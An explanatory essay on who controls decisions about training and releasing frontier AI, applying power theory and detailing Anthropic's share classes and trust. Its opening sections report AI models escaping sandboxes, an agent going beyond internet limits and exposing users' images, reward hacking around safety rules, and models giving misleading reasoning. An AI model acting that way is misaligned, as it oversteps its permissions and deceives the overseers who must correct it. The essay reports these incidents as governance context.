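# Who controls the development of advanced AI, and how their motives shape the outcome

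## What is being decided, and who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. As of December 2026, there are only a few frontier developers, nearly all in the United States and China. Their executives and directors, along with some investors, suppliers and government officials, face the same questions with each new model: whether to train it, whether to use it internally, whether and to whom to release it, whether to sell it to armed forces, how much to spend on making it safe, and whether to stop altogether. All of these questions came up in practice in the year or so before December 2026.

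A developer first trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its output improves. This takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first phase of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, which means how reliably a model pursues what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training because of incidents. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company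 had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch, describes a pause in September in both the training and the evaluation of OpenAI's strongest models. In one of the incidents before that pause, an AI agent found a gap in the company's limits on internet access, reached public chatbot services and exposed users' images.

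A developer can use a model internally long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate safeguards for each. Internal deployment is little known but important, because the developer can use a new model for research on the next one. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls the wait experimental and presents it as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

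Release is the decision the public notices. In September, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. A company can also release a model in stages. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

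Military sales raise a different problem, since the buyer may want uses that the seller refuses. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while US forces were still using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

Spending on safety is less visible and competes with everything else a developer could do with its chips. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20%.

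*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described colleagues who doubt that the newest models can ever be sold, and some who want to stop training new models entirely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So far the companies have paused for a time and then resumed.

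### The developers and the distances between them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are the leading developers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, ranks them on an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among 74 models, with 65 points. In mid-November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points, up from its predecessor's 57, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

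The five-point gap between first and third is small, and the order depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested the same companies' models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. Amodei, who has good reason to watch his competitors closely, writes that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay can therefore use up a good part of a company's lead.

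Meta and SpaceX's AI division come next, and both are harder to place. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, two points behind Anthropic's best model at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). The testers have since replaced that index with a harder version, so this score can't be compared with the November ones. Meta has competed hardest on price. Its small Muse Ember model scores 36, the same as Anthropic's small model, at a third of the cost per task.

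The leading Chinese developers mostly publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Customers of a closed model can only send it requests over the internet. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, leads this group; its main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177.

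Open models may be more than three months behind closed ones. On 24 October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Three days later, a new version of the index came out, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private, and Kimi scored 11 points below GPT-6 Astra. A likely reason is that models learn the style, and sometimes the answers, of public tests. The new index also changed some of the subjects it covers, which may explain part of the drop.

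Chips are another constraint on the Chinese companies. According to Segal, the US had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, in May 2025, and China had 15%.

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The decisions about training and internal use concern those models, and nobody outside can say with confidence whose are most advanced, or by how much.

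It is unusual for private companies to hold this position. Segal points out that public money drove the breakthroughs in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. In AI, however, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. Company law therefore governs how the decisions are made, and four of its terms recur in accounts of who controls a developer.

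- A board of directors is the group with legal responsibility for running a company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them.
- Classes of shares are kinds of stock with different rights. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the founder can outvote people who own more of the company.
- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must balance against the financial interests of shareholders. Anthropic is one.
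- A purpose trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property, such as voting shares, to advance a stated aim and not to enrich named people.

How these pieces fit together, and whose word is final, differs from company to company.

### Three routes from a decision to a catastrophe

The developers want to build AI much more capable than their current products. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and compute, but adds that other researchers doubt it. Mills's sources say that the unreleased models have not reached superintelligence, though recent advances shocked the people who work on them.

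Amodei argues that the danger on the way there depends on what builders and governments choose to do, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. This is also his case for founding Anthropic, so he has an interest in its being true. But the claim doesn't rest on his word alone, because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on what its developer does before release. A decision can go badly wrong in at least three ways.

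One risk is that haste leaves a model misaligned. Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward without doing what the test was meant to check, for instance by getting round a safety rule. Researchers have caught much of this by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit that reasoning or give a misleading version of it. If models become smarter than their makers, one researcher told Mills, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A developer in a hurry has less time to find such faults and more reason to explain them away, and a sufficiently capable model with the wrong aims could prevent anyone from correcting it. The testimony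 is anonymous and outsiders cannot check it, but the pauses at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic suggest that the leaders of both companies take the problem seriously enough to slow down.

Another is the release of dangerous capabilities. Here the model may do what its user asks, but the user wants to break into a power grid or make a pathogen. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. A closed developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model. None of these safeguards works once the weights are public, because other people can run copies on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser,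 using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Because of this hazard, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write such attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Theft also puts copies outside the developer's control, which is why Anthropic counted the security of its weights among its reasons for delay.

The remaining danger can arise even when the model works properly and no customer is malicious. If a system far more capable than any person or institution obeys the few people who control it, those people gain its capabilities. Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new kinds of weapon to seize power, and a government that commanded such a system could do much the same. The result would be power concentration, in which very few people control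 decisions that affect everyone and nobody can remove them. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials already make the important choices in private meetings, without political accountability. That is a fair complaint about 2026, but elections, courts and competitors can still displace all of them. Whether advanced AI could make such people impossible to remove is a separate and much-disputed question.

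A choice that lowers one of these dangers can raise another. Some of Mills's sources want companies to keep their strongest models internal permanently and give outsiders only products built on them. That would make the models harder for criminals to reach. But a misaligned model would still be running on the developer's own systems, and unreleased models running there were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Restricting access this way would also leave one company with abilities that nobody else has.

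To understand any decision about frontier AI, we need to know who can change it and what they want. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profit before safety, but wanting a different decision has not given them the power to make it. An executive may have that power but see no reason to use it.

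## What it means to have power over a decision

Having power over a decision means being able to change it in the direction one wants. The political theorist Brian Barry defined power in much this way, and *Power and luck* (2012) discusses how he distinguished it from luck. People sometimes get what they want when the same thing would have happened without them. Suppose an official asks a developer to hold back a model, and the developer does so. The official had power only if the developer would otherwise have released the model, and was lucky if it had already decided to wait for more tests.

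Power is also limited to particular people and particular matters. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) argues that "X has power" is an empty statement until we add over whom, since a person can dominate one colleague and defer to another. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a traffic policeman, whose power over a citizen may cover only the citizen's driving. Similarly, a chief executive might have complete control over what a company trains next but none over whether it may export the result.

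### The forms that power takes

Formal authority is the right to make decisions under a law, charter or contract. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the formal right. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model of how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority. They start with companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

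The model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who recommends projects. Both put effort into finding out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal, because his favourite is likely to be of some use to her and choosing blindly could be much worse. If neither succeeds, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With *E* at 20% and *e* at 80%, the superior makes the choice 20% of the time and the subordinate 64%, although she had the right to overrule him every time. In the remaining 16% of cases, no project goes ahead.

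The superior's expected benefit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well his favourite serves her, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. When *α* is close to 1, she loses little by rubber-stamping. When it is low, her ignorance is expensive.

Real authority shifts towards subordinates when their superior is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A board that first saw a model's safety results a few days before launch would be in the same position. It would need its own source of information. More formal power might not help, because in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate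 whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may tell her less if she can overrule him.

A veto lets its holder stop a decision but not impose another. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined veto players as the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change. American legislation needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the president. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their aims move further apart. Whether that makes AI safer depends on what happens by default. One person can keep a model in the laboratory if five people must all approve its release, but can also keep training going if all five must agree to pause it.

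Both of these forms concern proposals that somebody has already made. Another way to control a decision is to set the agenda, so that some proposals never come up. A long dispute over this began with Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl looked at decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Dahl counted the people whose proposals succeeded as the most influential, and found that they differed from one area to the next. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses "nondecision-making", the practice of confining actual decisions to safe issues. The same objection would apply to a study of a frontier developer whose board votes on every release date but never on whether to train the next model.

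The idea is hard to use because an issue can be missing from an agenda for innocent reasons. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Debnam complained that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community thinks. If an executive struck a proposed pause from the board's agenda, there may be a draft, an email or a witness. But if nobody proposed a pause because everyone at the company assumed that the next model must be bigger, there is no such evidence to find, and perhaps nobody exercised power. Steven Lukes thought, in 1974, that shaping what people want could be a form of power. Even if that is true, an investigator would still have to show who did the shaping.

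Even a complete record of votes can mislead us about who has power. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, yet the president hardly has power over it. A board that has approved every release may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so powerful that executives bring it only what it will accept. To tell which, we would need to know what the executives dropped or changed before the meeting.

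Some people outside the meeting have power because those inside need something from them. Emerson expressed this as *P*<sub>AB</sub> = *D*<sub>BA</sub>, meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B can get it more easily elsewhere. Compute is the obvious example in AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls compute a measurable bottleneck that determines who takes part in AI innovation.

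Emerson's theory gives exactly four ways to balance a relationship in which one side depends more on the other. A developer that relied on a single chip supplier could learn to train models with less compute or find a second supplier. It could also make itself more valuable to the supplier, for example as a prestigious customer, or band together with the other customers so that the supplier had nowhere else to sell. When two parties depend on each other, their power over each other doesn't cancel out. If the supplier earns most of its revenue from the developer, each can seriously harm the other, and each has to take the other's wishes into account.

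Employees, customers and investors who dislike a decision can leave or object, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Exit is a strong threat when the people leaving have somewhere to go and the organisation can't easily replace them, as Emerson's equation implies. The threat also makes objections more effective, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave over its dismissal of Sam Altman. But people can carry out the threat only once, and a safety researcher who resigns in protest will not be there to object to the next release. Hirschman observed that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics.

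### Fame, influence and responsibility

Fame is easily mistaken for power. Emerson suspected that calling someone powerful without saying over whom might reflect only a halo effect of reputation. A famous scientist may be unable to delay a training run by a day, while an obscure official who handles export licences may be able to delay a shipment of chips for months.

Influence is closer to power, and the boundary between them depends partly on how power is defined. Barry's definition includes an adviser who persuades a chief executive, but Bachrach and Baratz's does not, because it requires a conflict between the two sides and a threatened penalty that makes one of them give way. The narrower definition is more helpful for working out who controls a decision, because an adviser's effect lasts only as long as the executive is willing to listen. The exception is an adviser who is the executive's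 only source of information, and who therefore has real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

Bachrach and Baratz say that a threat works only if the other side understands what it is being told to do, sees the penalty as a real loss, would rather obey than suffer it, and believes that it will follow. If the threat fails and the side that made it has to carry out the penalty, they call the result force, not power. For example, the Pentagon showed that it could hurt Anthropic when it designated the company a supply chain risk, but if it was trying to change the company's terms, having to go that far suggests that the threat alone had failed.

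Responsibility is different again, since people can have a duty to act without the means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey on the subject. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants with relevant expertise rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 to 5.

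Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study groups together, received 4 or 5 on most of them. Members of the public whom AI affects mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and 79% of them were from Europe or North America.

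These ratings don't show who is able to act, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should, or whose action would be pivotal. The experts drew on all three meanings in their comments. One cited causal influence, holding developers responsible because they decide how a model is designed. Another appealed to obligation, writing that protecting the public "ultimately falls on" governments. A third considered capability and excused the public because it lacks "agency and systemic leverage".

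The gap is widest for the companies that provide infrastructure. Saeri and colleagues report in one passage that the experts assigned these companies comparatively low responsibility, and in another that the experts rated them moderate to high on many risks. The category also combined compute suppliers with data suppliers. Whatever the right rating, a company that controls scarce chips can delay a training run even if it has no duty to prevent the harm that run might cause.

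### Finding out who has power over a given decision

In the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) gives a long catalogue of who might shape advanced AI. The second part of the review sorts the options for governing AI into key actors, their levers, and pathways to influence. A key actor is one whose decisions significantly affect how advanced AI turns out, either directly or by strongly affecting the decisions of others. A lever is a tool that a key actor can use to shape AI development, the conditions around it, or the choices of other key actors. A key decision is a choice to use one's levers in a way that directly affects the outcome and is hard to reverse. A pathway to influence is a way for someone else, who need not be a key actor, to get a key actor to use a lever or leave it alone.

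Maas lists levers for several groups. Developers' levers include a board's authority to pause research, and the chip industry's include shutdown mechanisms built into chips. Governments have levers such as licences, export controls and nationalisation, and activists can use lawsuits, boycotts and walkouts. Pathways are less direct than levers. For example, employees can make a company more cautious by putting their warnings in writing, because a court is then more likely to hold the company liable.

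This is a good checklist, but it does not rank the actors by importance, and Maas points out that the ranking varies hugely with one's view of the problem. The checklist is also out of date, since it includes Inflection, Adept and Aleph Alpha among the leading companies pursuing AGI, and none of them is now a leading developer. General facts about an industry can also be a poor guide to a particular decision. The review gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics chips and Nvidia 20%. Those shares make sense for a market that includes the graphics chips in ordinary computers, but an investigator who relied on them would look at the wrong supplier for a frontier training run.

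It is better to start from a single decision and work outwards.

1. Name the decision, with the company, the model and the date, and note what will happen if nobody does anything.
2. List everyone who must agree. Charters, contracts and laws identify the holders of formal authority. Then find out whose reports and recommendations those people usually accept.
3. List everyone who can block the decision, including people who never sign anything, such as a judge or the only engineers able to carry it out.
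4. For each person on either list, ask who could replace them and how quickly. Then ask the same about the replacers, until you reach someone whom nobody can remove or arrive back at a name you already have.
5. For each person, write down what they need from others, and how long it would take to get it elsewhere.

The result is a map of the decision structure, meaning the people who can make, block or reverse a decision, together with the rules and dependencies that connect them.

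For example, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger its June 2026 release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Under such an arrangement, officials can veto each customer's access. Whether they already had that power when they made the request depends on what they could have done to OpenAI if it had refused, and on whether OpenAI believed they would do it. The third and fifth steps cover these points, which an account based only on the request would miss.

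Time matters in the last two steps. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a supplier has a lot of power over a developer if replacing it takes half a year, but very little if it takes a week. Similarly, the power to dismiss executives may come too late to affect the decision in question if using it takes a year.

The same company can also have quite different power structures for different decisions. A public release needs willing customers, and it gives officials and courts something to react to. The company can use a model internally without customers or an announcement, and people who don't know about that decision can't block it.

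### Counting votes

When the people who must agree do so by voting, we can calculate part of their power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often each voter is decisive. To calculate it, we list every combination of voters with enough votes to pass a motion, then count a voter as decisive in each combination that would fail without them. A voter's index is their share of the total count for all voters.

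Suppose three blocks of shareholders hold 50.1%, 30% and 19.9% of the votes (the first figure is the founders' vote at Anthropic). Under simple majority rule, four combinations can pass a motion: the first block alone, the first with the second, the first with the third, and all three. The first block is decisive in all four because the other two together have only 49.9%. Neither of the others is ever decisive, since the first can pass a motion without them. The first block therefore has all the power even though it holds barely half the votes.

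Now suppose a motion needs 75%. The first and second blocks can pass it with their combined 80.1%, but the first and third have exactly 70%, which isn't enough. The motion can pass only with the first two blocks or with all three. In both cases, it fails if either the first or the second block withdraws, while the third makes no difference. The first two therefore have half the power each and the third has none. The table also shows the results for two other rules.

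| Votes needed | Block with 50.1% | Block with 30% | Block with 19.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All votes | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With the same votes, the smallest block has no power under simple majority rule, a fifth of the power under a two-thirds rule, and none at 75%. A block's power therefore depends on the threshold, and companies often set different thresholds for different matters. The threshold also affects what kind of power a block has. Under simple majority rule, the largest block is enough to pass any decision. At 75%, the largest and second-largest blocks each have only a veto.

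The index has serious limits because it treats every combination of voters as equally likely and counts only votes. It leaves out persuasion, so it doesn't reflect the fact that the second block always follows the first one's advice. It also leaves out threats. If the third block owned the data centre where the company trains its models, the others would listen to it whatever its score. The index also leaves out control over information. If all three blocks rely on the chief executive's account of a model's risks, the chief executive may decide the matter without casting a vote. The index is useful for the second and third steps of the procedure, but the remaining steps need other evidence.

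### Asking the decision-makers

One way to get that evidence is to ask the people involved. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on personalised questionnaires sent to 12 decision-makers in academia, government, business and civil society in North America and Europe. The questions covered 13 "levers of power". This notion is broader than Maas's because it includes norms, labels and the spread of ideas as well as regulators and formal governance. Respondents rated their own influence from 1 to 5, described a typical week, and said whether they could have a coffee with a superior able to make major changes. The researchers compared the answers with each person's published work and turned them into fictional portraits with real quotations. The abstract mentions twelve portraits, but the paper prints ten.

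Most respondents felt able to change their organisations, even those in a national senate and a large religious congregation. Their reasoning did not always match their sector, so it is risky to infer what people want from where they work. An executive at a large technology company reported making some choices for the social good, while an academic weighed projects by cost-effectiveness.

Nearly all the respondents said that stakeholders could contact them, but Mackenzie and colleagues think this is at odds with how inaccessible most respondents are to the general public. One civil servant agreed that the public could get in touch, but refused to answer most questions and asked not to be identified in any way.

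Mackenzie and colleagues finish with five hypotheses for others to test: that informal methods are gaining on formal ones, that business marketing and community disengagement dominate institutions, that large technology companies are working strategically on both formal and informal power, that informal influence remains elitist, and that collective action is growing rapidly. The hypotheses about community disengagement and collective action conflict, and a table in the study describes collective interest organisations as "few and far between". The study's 12 respondents are too few to settle which is right, and Mackenzie and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise.

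None of the study's ten portraits mentions a decision to train or release a frontier model. Even if some had, people's ratings of their own influence reflect how powerful they feel and can't show what would have happened without them. People may overrate their influence, or have good reason to play down a role that would embarrass them. Anonymity probably made some of them willing to take part, but it also prevents anyone else from checking their ratings.

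Questionnaires are a good way to find out whom people talk to, whose advice they trust and what they believe they are allowed to do, little of which appears in a charter. They would reveal more about power if they included questions about one recent decision: who saw the first draft, who objected, what changed afterwards, and what the respondent would have done if overruled. An investigator could then put the same questions to the other people at the meeting and compare their answers with the minutes.

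## Who has the final say inside an AI company

At the leading developers, executives make most of the decisions about training and release, and directors can dismiss the executives. Formally, the final say belongs to whoever can appoint and remove the directors. Charters and stock-market filings are good evidence of who holds that power, but much poorer evidence of who approves a particular model. Even a clear right to dismiss someone may not be effective in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he was back within days.

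### Anthropic's two majorities

Anthropic had to disclose who controls it before it first sold shares to the public in the United States in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) rightly calls the company's structure "novel". The company has five classes of shares. One body chooses most of the directors, another decides the outcome of every general shareholder vote, and most shareholders can do neither.

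| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
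| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides most other shareholder questions. The Class F share has 50.1% of that vote, so nobody can outvote it. A majority of the seven co-founders directs the share's vote, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. The Amodeis would need two of the others to form a majority.

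These votes depend little on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By those figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F vote. The founders could also give away 98% of their shares and still keep it, so they would still have it after giving away the 80% that each has pledged.

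If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes. Seven founders who all vote yes or no will always produce a majority, but six can tie. If one founder left, outside shareholders could therefore get their first real chance to decide a vote.

The other majority is on the board, where the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust is a purpose trust, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this legal form, which permits directors to put the public first but doesn't make them answer to the public if they don't. When Anthropic set up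 the trust in 2023, the trustees could choose one of five directors, a number that was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The trustees can also remove the four directors they appoint, so in principle they could replace all four with people who would dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. The founders could still keep him on the board, since they control the other three seats.

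The trustees cannot simply order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that under the S-1 they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They can advise, and they can choose different directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, seems to conflict with this because it describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the trust blocks decisions through the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force shortly before the share sale required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trust's directors would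 then have time to try to stop the transfer.

### How secure the trust's majority is

The trust needs four of the seven board seats for a majority, and for part of 2026 it had only three. According to loops, Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including both Amodeis. The charter gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so for about five months he would have won if the board had split along those lines, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter. No such split is on record, but the trustees had let their most important power lapse in a year when Anthropic was making decisions about some very dangerous models.

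Another weak point is that one of the trust's four choices for director needs an additional approval, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Without it, the trustees would again have only three directors of their own.

The trustees answer mostly to one another. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and a majority of them appoints any new trustee. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on the committee. The notice gives her early warning and a chance to object, but no veto over new trustees.

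Whether the trustees would stand up to the founders depends a good deal on who they are. Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. All four have had careers outside Anthropic, which ought to make it easier to oppose the company. None of them is an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic says the trust has expertise in that field, among others. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good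 governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't assess a model's test results themselves will have to rely on Anthropic's account of them or find their own advisers.

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports the move without suggesting anything improper. Still, the rule that trustees have no financial stake is weaker if a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company, because a trustee who hoped for one would have a reason not to antagonize people there.

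### Who can override the trust, and what happens when founders leave

From the beginning, critics worried that shareholders could disable the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a clause that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had disclosed the clause but not the size of the majority required. The trust's defenders could reply that any body with this much power needs a failsafe in case the trustees go wrong. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the investors' ability to end the arrangement as a "kill switch".

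The share sale appears to have shifted the power to threaten the trust from outside investors acting together to people who work at Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. This is probably better for safety, since the employees include the people who know most about the models, and many joined because of the company's stated mission. However, their salaries and most of their wealth may depend on Anthropic's success, and they work for the founders whose proposal they would be voting on. If the trustees wanted to stop something very profitable, the employees would lose money by supporting them.

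Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several groups must agree. In Tsebelis's terms, each group is a veto player and the status quo is stable. That status quo includes both the founders' majority and the trust's.

That majority can end in one way without anyone's consent: the Class F share ceases to exist once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. A founder loses their place in that company by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters report on a draft of the filing. Until the share ceases to exist, each departure leaves power with fewer people, and with three founders left, two could direct 50.1% of the vote.

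Once the founders' share is gone, ordinary shareholders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. But the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a new investor couldn't be sure of replacing all three directors at one meeting. The Class T share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, which would make it far more important in ten years than it is today. But if advanced AI arrives as soon as some of the founders expect, the founders will still be in charge.

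None of this establishes who decides whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on such a release. In practice, Anthropic's executives presumably decide, and the directors can intervene if they hear about it in time.

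### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

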